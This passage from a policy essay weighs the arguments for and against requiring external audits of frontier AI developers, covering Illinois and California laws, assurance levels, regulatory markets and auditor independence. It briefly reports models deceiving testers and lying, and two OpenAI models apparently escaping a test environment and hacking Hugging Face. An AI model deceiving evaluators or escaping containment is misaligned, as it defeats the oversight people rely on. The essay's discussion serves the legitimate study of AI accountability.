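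Insiders know more than outsiders at present. NTIA conceded, in a passage BSA quotes, that "internal evaluations are more mature and robust currently than independent evaluations". But part of the gap exists because developers decide how much outsiders may see, so a company that restricts access can't fairly cite outsiders' ignorance as a reason to keep restricting it.

The second assumption is weaker. Schuett observes that the people who build a model often test it too. They want to release it quickly, so they may play down worrying results, perhaps without realising it. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests can find mistakes in how the developer ran them, scoring methods with hidden biases, and results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. If the developer of the chatbot in the earlier example found that it gave usable nerve agent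 instructions in 2 per cent of attempts, an outsider who phrased the requests differently might get 6 per cent. The Forum adds that developers may lack the data or expertise to test for highly specialised or classified dangers.

Insiders' knowledge is therefore a good reason to have internal audits and to make staff available to external auditors. But a company keeps its own experts when it hires an external auditor, so their knowledge is a poor reason not to hire one.

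### An internal audit unit for frontier developers

Schuett explains in detail how frontier developers could use their insiders' knowledge. He wants each developer to set up an internal audit unit, which he expects to catch several kinds of failure.

Some of these are failures of testing. A developer might never test for a particular dangerous ability, so the auditors would examine how it chooses its tests and find out what other companies test for. Laboratory results might not hold in everyday use, so the auditors could try to predict later results from early ones and learn how far to trust them. They could also sit in on discussions of test results and challenge generous interpretations. If they had the technical skill, they could check whether a model can deceive its testers.

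The auditors would also check whether the company follows its frontier AI framework. Several developers have promised to pause work on a model if their safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, conduct interviews and read documents to find out whether staff treat the framework as a formality. California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so an early warning from the auditors would also protect the company.

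A better-informed board might make better decisions. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because members felt he had withheld important information. Some of those members then had to resign. Schuett uses the episode to show how much can depend on what managers tell a board, though he admits nobody can know whether internal auditors would have changed the outcome.

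He also sees the unit as a contact point for whistleblowers. For example, an engineer might believe a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could go to the auditors, who could tell the board without sending sensitive information outside the company.

Schuett acknowledges that the unit would delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks internal auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the risk assessment. He replies that rushing can cost more, since Alphabet's market value fell by $100 billion after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example only weakly supports his proposal, because an audit of risk management would not necessarily catch an error in a demonstration. A more serious difficulty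 is that few people are trained in both AI and internal auditing. Managers may also find informal ways to influence the unit.

Although Schuett thinks an internal audit unit would often serve a developer's own interests, he writes that "we should not rely on voluntary adoption". Senior managers may see no need for one while the law doesn't require it, and it is unclear whether investors and business partners expect it. He also co-wrote *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (Thornton, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), which NTIA cites as recommending compulsory third-party audits of models and governance before and after release. He presents internal audit as a first step that developers should take even without a legal requirement, and his arguments for it give little support to people who want to avoid mandates.

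### Secrets and model weights

External auditors need information that companies normally protect. BSA warns that sharing it could expose trade secrets, force companies to hand over large amounts of personal data, and give attackers new ways to get in. For a frontier developer, the most damaging loss would probably be a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who stole them could run the model and remove its safeguards.

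Every extra person with access adds some risk, but how much depends on what the auditor receives. An auditor checking whether managers saw test results before a launch needs internal records, not the model's weights. An auditor testing a chatbot can send it prompts while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. The Illinois Act already lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises and leave without copies.

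NTIA also cites proposals for "structured transparency", under which auditors may ask specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data. An auditor of the lender described earlier could ask what share of the past borrowers in each group who repaid would have been approved. The lender's system would return 90 per cent and 84 per cent without showing the auditor any names or addresses.

BSA itself notes that professional standards require accountants to keep their clients' information confidential, and legislators could impose the same duty on AI auditors. So concern about secrets is a better argument for secure access than for no access. Security rules that stop auditors from taking notes or repeating a test on their own equipment will still slow them down and may cause them to miss things. The Frontier Model Forum warns that exact replication may be impossible when it depends on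 company secrets or on infrastructure that a developer can't safely share.

A developer whose own defences are inadequate also has a reason to let an outsider look for the gaps. Schuett cites a 2024 report by RAND, a research organisation, suggesting that frontier developers could not then defend themselves against the most capable attackers.

### The missing standards

BSA mainly objects that AI auditing isn't ready. It contrasts the field with finance, where accounting rules specify what auditors should check and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for auditors, inspects their firms and disciplines them. AI has few agreed standards, little oversight of auditors, and probably too few people who can do the work. BSA concludes that governments should not require external audits until there are "consensus-based, international standards" for them.

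NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, opposed the audit requirement in an Illinois bill in May 2026. "Companies cannot comply with auditing standards that do not yet exist," it wrote in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). It asked legislators to remove the requirement, or to commission a study and delay the requirement until the necessary standards and auditors existed. It predicted that audits without clear criteria would become "theater".

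The premise that external auditors lack common standards is largely correct. NTIA called the shortage of agreed technical standards a barrier to assurance, and the Frontier Model Forum says that inconsistent methods make assessors' results hard to compare. But Schuett notes that there is no methodology for internal audits of frontier AI either. If missing standards make external audits unreliable, the same is true of internal audits, whose errors fewer people are in a position to notice.

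How much the gap matters also depends on what the auditor has to judge. In Illinois, an auditor doesn't need an international standard to check whether a developer kept the promises in its own framework. "Meaningful human oversight" is harder to judge. NetChoice asked whether it requires a person to review every decision, review every tenth decision, or only monitor the system remotely. An auditor could describe what the company does but would have no agreed basis for calling that oversight meaningful.

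BSA's comparison with finance also omits the order of events. US law began requiring listed companies to have independent audits in the 1930s, but Congress did not create the oversight board until 2002, after major accounting scandals. A mandate can therefore come before mature oversight, though audits can fail badly in the meantime.

Another worry is that a mandate would lock immature audit methods into law. Business Roundtable warned that technology-specific standards can quickly become outdated. Illinois avoided this by not naming a method, but NetChoice then objected that the law was too vague. Legislators could answer both complaints by putting the duty to audit in the statute and letting a specialist body update the methods. California has taken a step in this direction by telling a state agency to set criteria for recognising verification organisations.

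The remaining danger is false reassurance. If the first auditors only confirm that documents exist, the public may take their reports as proof of safety, and developers may later resist anything stricter. That is a reason to start with narrow audits and state plainly what they cover. The risk would justify waiting only if standards were likely to develop without auditors getting any practice.

### The burden on small firms

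Part of an audit's cost depends more on the system than on the size of the company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told NTIA that the main expenses were technical, legal and social expertise, data preparation and computing power. The Chamber of Commerce estimated the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". A $500,000 audit would cost a start-up that earns $5 million a year 10 per cent of its revenue, but a company that earns $500 million only 0.1 per cent.

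BSA therefore expects mandates to reduce competition, but expects impact assessments to let small companies rely on their existing staff. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar point about compliance costs in a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

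This is a strong argument against requiring the same audit from everyone, but a weak one against the Illinois law. NetChoice told legislators that start-ups would suffer disproportionately, but the law's revenue threshold exempts them from the audit. The drawback of such a threshold is that a small company with a dangerous model is exempt too. Legislators could instead require simpler audits of smaller companies, and one comment to NTIA recommended tiers of this kind.

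### Whether privacy makes staff more candid

Auditors depend on what staff tell them. Engineers who expect regulators or journalists to read the findings may write down less and answer questions more cautiously. On this view, a private audit finds more problems because people can admit mistakes without harming the company or themselves.

Schuett offers some support for the idea that staff disclose more when audit findings stay private. He expects some staff to oppose even an internal audit if they fear it will expose flaws in their work, especially if they could be personally liable. He also cites research on audits of computer systems in which honest communication and mutual trust were among the factors behind good audits. An internal auditor can build that trust over years, which is harder for someone who visits annually. But Schuett does not measure whether privacy increases disclosure,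 so the size of the effect is unknown.

Keeping audit findings private also doesn't remove the most obvious reason for staying silent. The engineer in Schuett's example is afraid of the research lead, who will find out about the complaint even if the public doesn't. Privacy could protect the lead more than it protects the engineer. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which California already provides, addresses the engineer's fear more directly.

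Where publicity discourages frankness, an auditor could publish the conclusions and keep the interviews confidential. The Illinois Act does not list frankness among its grounds for redacting a report, so a company's lawyers may advise staff to be careful about what they tell the auditor. Legislators could reduce that problem without abandoning external audits.

### Customers, insurers and courts

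Another argument is that carelessness already costs developers money, so they will commission audits when audits are worth having. BSA gives the example of cybersecurity, where the law generally doesn't require independent audits. Companies still buy them because customers ask for SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines how a company protects data, or for certificates under ISO 27001, an international security standard. Some US states also give legal protection to companies that meet such standards. Insurers could charge careless developers more, and courts can award damages to people harmed by an AI system.

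Customers are most likely to demand audits that protect them. A bank that stores its records with a software company will suffer if the records leak, so it asks for proof of security. But if a chatbot helps someone carry out a nerve agent attack, the victims may never have bought anything from its developer, and the developer's customers have less reason to ask about that risk. One commenter told NTIA that companies have few incentives to get external audits unless the law or their clients require them, and another predicted that market pressure would favour lax auditors.

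An insurer needs to know how risky a developer is before it can set a fair price. Without an independent check, the insurer must rely largely on what the developer chooses to disclose. Regulators would face a similar difficulty under BSA's proposal. They would need a reason to open an investigation, and would then be reading the company's own assessment of itself.

Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that the family of a school shooting victim is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised the attacker on using a firearm. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and in a large enough catastrophe the damage could exceed everything the company owns. The rules on liability are also in dispute. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the two companies were backing opposing Illinois bills on responsibility for AI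 catastrophes. OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. Such a shield would make the threat of lawsuits a much weaker substitute for audits.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI has moved from cautious interest in outside assessments to support for making them compulsory. NTIA overstated the company's position when it cited OpenAI's 2023 comment as saying that voluntary commitments "should suffice" on issues such as testing before release. In *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted on 12 June, OpenAI saw "a role" for voluntary commitments "even before new laws are fully implemented" and supported licences for developers of the most capable future models. It said independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable" but that the choice of assessors and criteria needed more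 work.

By March 2025, leading AI companies had stopped pleading for regulation and were asking for policies to help them grow and beat China, according to Axios (2025). OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 that year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In May 2026, it told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield in SB 3444, and it endorsed SB 315, as did Anthropic. This appeared to be the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill, according to Transformer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI as calling SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws".

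On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026). He endorsed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, although he would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationally. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, without mentioning that the company had lobbied against the bill. Six days later, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

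Lehane attributes OpenAI's new support for some of the California bills to a "recent jump in capabilities". A policy director at the Secure AI Project, which campaigned for SB 315, welcomed OpenAI's endorsement of that bill as a very positive change. Transformer was less sure of the reason, suggesting that the company might now better appreciate the stakes or that Lehane might be "reading the room".

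Others see a commercial motive. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, comments that companies that ask for regulation usually want a particular kind. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require more monitoring and stronger security during model development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" that protects established developers from smaller rivals, but accepted that the safeguards might be necessary even if OpenAI gained from them. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the request could help OpenAI reassure regulators and investors after two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July.

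The moat theory fits SB 315 poorly because small rivals are exempt, though it would fit better if legislators later lowered the revenue threshold. A simpler explanation for OpenAI and Anthropic's endorsement is that the audit won't be very hard to pass, since the developer writes the framework and chooses the auditor. Transformer infers from their support that the two companies don't expect compliance to be burdensome. But NetChoice called the same requirement "impossible" less than two weeks after they endorsed it.

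## The case for requiring external audits, and how they could be arranged

Supporters and opponents of a mandate agree that developers know far more about their systems than anyone else does. Supporters conclude that outsiders need to examine these systems, and that developers should not decide whether that happens. The argument has five steps.

1. A developer gains from favourable findings about its own system.
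2. Much of the evidence is private, so outsiders cannot check those findings.
3. If the findings are wrong, the harm can reach people who never chose the product.
4. Someone independent should therefore examine the private evidence.
5. Developers with a lot to hide will not volunteer for this, so the law has to require it.

The first step matters only if a developer's interest in a quick release distorts its findings, which is an empirical question. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a system early to meet a launch date. They also cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves.

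The claim about private evidence is better supported. Published results rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result. Some details should stay secret because they would help an attacker, so asking developers to publish more can solve only part of the problem. Official auditors can also have trouble getting evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software company for its data, failed to give the state's auditors credible and complete records in time.

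Some uses of AI already routinely harm bystanders, such as borrowers and job applicants, who do not choose the software that assesses them. Estimates of the risk of catastrophes, such as a nerve agent attack, are forecasts.

Some evidence suggests that independent testers find things insiders miss. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and identified safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But those developers had agreed to the tests, and an audit might be less useful when the company is reluctant and has hired the auditor itself.

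The weakest step in the argument is the claim that developers with more to hide are less likely to volunteer for audits. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators at the end of 2025, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. That doesn't prove the second group had more to hide. Companies that release their models' weights, for instance, have less need to invite testers in, because anyone can download the model and test it. The argument is stronger without the assumption that companies avoid audits to hide something. An audit takes time and money, so a careful developer that pays for one is at a disadvantage against a rival that makes the same claims without checking them.

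Even if every empirical premise is true, a mandate rests on the value judgement that protecting strangers justifies some cost to developers who were careful anyway. Legislators have often accepted this only after a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders backed the federal safety law of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would not succeed commercially without it.

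### What outputs can and cannot reveal

The argument for requiring external audits assumes that an independent auditor would see more than a customer does. Most outside evaluators have had "black-box" access, which means they can only send a model prompts and read its replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains what black-box access leaves out.

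The number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, so a black-box auditor can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. The auditor also cannot test a model separately from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may lack the knowledge, or a filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model and removes the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

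With "white-box" access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and internal activity. The auditor can then calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing which prompts might cause a failure. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples. If the chatbot that gave usable instructions in 2 per cent of attempts started giving them nearly every time, its safety training would have hidden the ability without removing it.

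Internal access can occasionally provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a chatbot adjusts its answers to flatter conservative or liberal users. Sample conversations could only reveal cases where it did. Finding that the model's internal activity did not distinguish between the two groups at all would be much stronger evidence that it treats them alike.

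Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, code, internal test results and the reasons for design decisions. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets, for example, found child abuse material that others had overlooked. Casper and colleagues expect developers to resist, because deeper access could expose poor performance and create legal liability. They also worry that black-box audits will become the accepted norm simply because they came first.

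More recent experiments suggest that the value of access depends on what the auditor is looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained software to audit models and varied the software's size, its level of access to a model, and the number of queries it could make.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small models. Seeing inside the models reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing software was large enough. On this evidence, someone checking the lender's model for bias against recent immigrants would gain more from running extra test cases than from seeing inside the model.

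Access mattered far more in another task, where the developer cheated by sometimes passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to the model's internal layers raised the average score to roughly 0.7.

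They also tested whether the software could detect when four large language models were lying. With access to one layer of the models' internal activity and 100 transcripts, it scored 0.92, slightly better than its 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal activity. But even with full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the models told kinds of lies it had not been trained on.

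The fairness and cheating experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier systems. The results still give legislators a reason to base auditors' level of access on the aim of the audit. An auditor who has to consider whether the developer is being dishonest needs to see more than outputs, but can still make mistakes even with deep access.

### Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance

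Brundage and colleagues propose a scale that rates how far readers can trust an audit by how much access the auditors had. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, behaviour the developer did not intend, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Their scheme excludes slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

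The auditor would examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware matters because records of its use might reveal a large training run that the company never mentioned. Examining the decision-making would help the auditor judge how far to trust everything else.

A narrower audit could be accurate and still mislead. An auditor might approve the main public chatbot while staff use a riskier model internally. A model that behaves well in conversation might become dangerous when other software lets it carry out long chains of actions. The servers that store the model's weights might be vulnerable even if the public service is well defended.

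The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could catch | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of a system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between paperwork and practice |
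| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Part of the models' internal workings; detailed safety documents; decision records; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; broken promises in the areas examined | Secret systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; authority to examine any process | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with monitoring equipment or hardware |
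| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Physical inspection of hardware; surprise visits; several independent teams | Deliberate deception by a determined company | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it, and might conclude only that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks whether managers followed the release procedure. AAL-4 draws on ideas from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

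They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leaders, who might be defined as companies that had come within three months of the best in the past year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments started soon. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to admit a few embedded assessors, whose access may come close to AAL-2.

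The Illinois audit resembles AAL-2 in its use of unredacted documents and its detailed review of internal controls, but the Act does not clearly entitle the auditor to test a model, which even AAL-1 involves.

A high level means the auditor has good grounds for the conclusion, which could be that the company's safeguards are terrible. The risk is that companies will advertise the level as if it were a grade for safety.

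Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI for sensitive fields such as health and defence. They also want governments to settle whether ordinary insurance policies cover harm from AI. If insurers knew they would have to pay, they would have a reason to ask for audits. The paper also proposes accreditation for auditors, a public body to oversee them, and research to make the higher levels of auditing practical.

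Brundage and colleagues stop short of recommending a particular mandate. They see one as a hedge in case market pressure proves too weak, but warn that it could burden developers without making anyone safer, and note that existing laws contain few substantive standards for an auditor to apply. Yet they want every frontier developer to take part, and they concede that some do not sell to governments and that one, Safe Superintelligence, may have few outside customers. Those concessions are a stronger argument for a mandate than their recommendations are. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if audits became common.

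### Who chooses, who pays and who can punish

A law that requires external audits has to specify who appoints the auditor. The main options are to let the developer hire one, to make it choose from a list of licensed bodies, or to have government staff do the audit.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can impose sanctions | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | A regulator or court, if the law allows; the auditor can only report | The auditor is lenient to keep the client |
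| Licensed body in a regulatory market | The developer, from a list of licence holders | The developer | The licensed body, within its authority; the government, by revoking its licence | Developers pick lenient bodies and the government does not notice |
| Government inspection | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The government | Inspectors lack expertise or face political pressure |

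Letting the developer hire the auditor is the simplest arrangement, and Illinois has adopted it. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on those ratings when buying securities backed by risky mortgages, and the securities then collapsed in value.

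Illinois forbids paying auditors based on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues support such a ban but consider it insufficient, since the auditor may still hope for future work or access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management standards call for independent review but give little guidance on how to achieve it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a scale for grading independence. It ranks a firm that the audited company hires and pays above a second team inside the company but below a genuine third party, such as a regulator.

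Financial auditing has other safeguards, including waiting periods before auditors can take a job with a client and limits, usually 10 or 15 per cent, on how much of an audit firm's income can come from one company. The income limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because a firm whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20 per cent of its income from each.

A developer that invites an auditor can also limit the audit. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The three researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. A legal right to information, such as the one Illinois has enacted, would remove some of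 these limits even if the developer still picked the auditor.

### Regulatory markets and licensed verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government license private regulators and require developers to buy their services. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. They first published the idea in 2019.

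Proponents of regulatory markets argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the rules to industry gives companies control over choices that belong to the public. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving it. Each developer chooses a regulator and can switch to another. The regulator can impose requirements or collect fines under its contract with the developer and with the government's authorisation. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

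Hadfield and Clark apply this to biological weapons. The government would require every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company by a set date. A panel of experts would license companies whose work justifies high confidence that current attack methods cannot get a model to help people produce certain biological toxins. The panel would decide what "high confidence" means and could add precise measurements later.

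A regulatory market would fix a weakness in the Illinois law, which lets developers set their own limits on dangerous abilities. The government would set the required outcome, so a developer could not pass by raising its own limit.

Competition is supposed to make private regulators cheaper and more inventive without making them lax, because all of them must achieve the government's outcome to keep their licences. This works only if the government can measure the outcome. It can compare car accident rates between regulators, but it has no way to count the biological attacks that good red-teaming prevented, and a lax regulator's clients might go years without a disaster. The expert panel would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the technical skill that Hadfield and Clark think governments lack.

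The market also needs enough customers to support several regulators, and there are only a few frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark suggest capping each regulator's market share. But if a government had licensed only two regulators, officials might hesitate to revoke either licence, because that would leave every developer with the same regulator. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* describes an April 2024 workshop where 33 experts discussed whether the scheme was viable and how to implement it. Hadfield is a former director of the institute.

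An independent verification organisation (IVO) usually has a narrower job than a private regulator. It checks whether a system meets requirements that someone else has set. Kalkar and colleagues insist on this limit because they do not want private bodies to decide which risks deserve regulation. They also want each finding to apply only to a specific version and use of a system. A model might need an IVO's approval to screen job applicants but not to draft emails.

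They disagree with Hadfield and Clark about letting companies choose their own IVO. They propose that companies pay a compulsory fee, on a sliding scale, into a fund whose independent administrator assigns and pays the IVO. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient IVO with more work. The fee has precedents. American drug companies have helped pay for the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and listed companies fund the board that oversees their auditors. But the fund's administrator would become an obvious target for lobbying, and if it did its job badly, it could do as much damage as a badly functioning market.

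Assigning independent verification organizations (IVOs) to developers looks safer where failures are rare and catastrophic, because nobody can tell from results which IVOs are lax. Letting developers choose is easier to defend in areas like lending, where a regulator can measure approval rates afterwards. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence beyond a few studies on how alternative payment models perform, and did not recommend a model.

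### Legal protection in return for an audit

Some proposals would offer developers protection from lawsuits if they submit to checks. Supporters hope this will persuade companies to take part and will make the legal consequences more predictable. The protection is weak in Connecticut, which enacted a pilot IVO programme in May 2026. Verified companies there can use their verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, but a court can still find against them. A full liability shield would be stronger and would prevent some cases from succeeding.

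A liability shield is most valuable to a developer that expects to be sued, which gives careless companies a strong reason to look for an easy audit. If the audit missed a serious flaw, injured people could lose their claim to compensation through no fault of their own. Brundage and colleagues think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a system and the developer could not have prevented it even by following best practice. They warn that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

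Auditors want protection from lawsuits too. A developer whose share price fell after a bad report could sue a small audit firm and ruin it, so the firm might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. The draft Great American AI Act would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, so it would cover careless work as well as honest criticism. Brundage and colleagues prefer to protect only auditors who follow recognised good practice, and they want to avoid a situation in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

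### Inspection by government staff

Government inspectors do not depend on developers for repeat business, and they can have powers that no private auditor has. Drug regulators decide whether a company can sell its product, and the European Commission can already demand access to general-purpose AI models.

Brundage and colleagues nonetheless want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, adapt too slowly, and would gain too much power if they controlled all the checks. Kalkar and colleagues also mention salary caps, funding cuts and changes of political direction. A government that relies on a model for defence might be reluctant to fail it.

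The point about expertise is less convincing than it sounds. By Brundage and colleagues' own figures, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a yearly budget of £66 million. They estimate that METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. At least one government had assembled a larger team than two of the best-known private evaluators combined. The American equivalent was much smaller, which suggests that the obstacle is partly a political choice about funding.

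The concern about concentrated power is harder to answer. A hostile administration that controlled every inspection could more easily punish or favour a particular developer. Using private auditors, while the government keeps the power to repeat their work, would reduce that danger but lead to some duplication.

### Objections to audits themselves

Some critics doubt that audits will make AI safer, whoever carries them out. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, warn that a poor audit, or one without a clear standard, can make a harmful practice look acceptable. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can be worse than none if it leads regulators and the public to stop asking questions.

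Much of what people call auditing is weak. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing how AI components work together, found that most of the audits it covered had no external, independent auditor, and that more than 66 per cent were concepts or proposals.

The usual reply is that auditors should disclose what they saw and how they tested it. Kalkar and colleagues would also let an IVO conclude that it had too little evidence to judge, so that a company could not pass by withholding documents. These measures would help regulators and expert readers more than someone who sees only a headline announcing that a chatbot has passed an independent audit. Financial auditors have never fully corrected the public belief that a clean audit rules out fraud.

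Another objection is that the industry will capture its auditors. This can happen through money, but Kalkar and colleagues also describe a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers' staff know each other socially and think alike about which risks matter. Banning auditors from owning shares would not change that. The monoculture may help explain why American laws on frontier AI concentrate on catastrophes rather than the more ordinary harms that borrowers and job applicants face. Kalkar and her co-authors have an interest in this debate, since their organisations work on independent evaluation.

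Several proposals would put a public body in charge of the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want one modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors. It would have the power to revoke credentials, and many of its members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Manheim and colleagues propose an AI audit standards board that would keep revising methods as the technology changes, because they fear that fixed standards will multiply and go out of date.

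Kalkar and colleagues suggest that such a body could check auditors' work by reviewing a mixture of random audits, high-stakes audits and those that had attracted credible complaints. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Certifying bodies could also include simulated cases in an auditor's normal workload, as some forensic laboratories do, to see whether the auditor is as careful when it doesn't know it is being tested. This demanding design requires, besides the IVOs, a licensing body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator, a review panel, and organisations to certify staff, set standards and validate methods. Most of these do not yet exist for AI.

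Another problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measurement becomes a target, people improve the measurement and neglect what it was meant to track. A Chinese standard that Hadfield and Clark describe uses banks of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of the acceptable ones. A developer that obtained the questions could train its model to pass even if the model would still answer reworded versions of the forbidden questions.

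Auditors can keep their questions secret, change them often, and include distinctive items that would show whether a developer had trained on them. Brundage and colleagues recommend private tests of this kind but also want other auditors to be able to reproduce the results. These two aims conflict unless the overseer, or a second auditor bound by the same confidentiality rules, can see the questions.

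The broadest objection is that audits take the place of rules. Legislators can require an audit without deciding how much risk a model is allowed to pose, and then point to the audit as proof that they have acted. The Illinois law is open to this criticism because it lets developers set the limits. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would allow government action only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. Under such a law, no official would have the power to respond to lesser failures, even if auditors reported many of them.

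Audits could also lead to better rules, since officials know little about how developers' safeguards fail. Kalkar and colleagues want policymakers to receive anonymous summaries of recurring failures across many audits. These summaries would improve the rules only if legislators acted on them, which an audit mandate would not require.

People outside the industry and government can apply some of that pressure. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to publish assessments of the audits themselves. Kalkar and colleagues want the people an AI system affects to help test it. In an accessibility audit, for example, people with disabilities would try the system at home and at work. They might notice failures that a biological weapons specialist would never look for. Researchers who probe a system without the company's permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, so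 Brundage and colleagues want protection for good-faith testing. A developer could grant much of that protection in its terms of service without waiting for a law.

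## What audits cost and why developers may do too few

People who want a legal mandate believe that developers would otherwise buy too few external audits. A developer has a financial reason to buy one only if it expects the audit to save or earn more than it costs. That calculation leaves out most of the harm a flaw would do to other people, and it includes several costs besides the auditor's fee.

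### Fees

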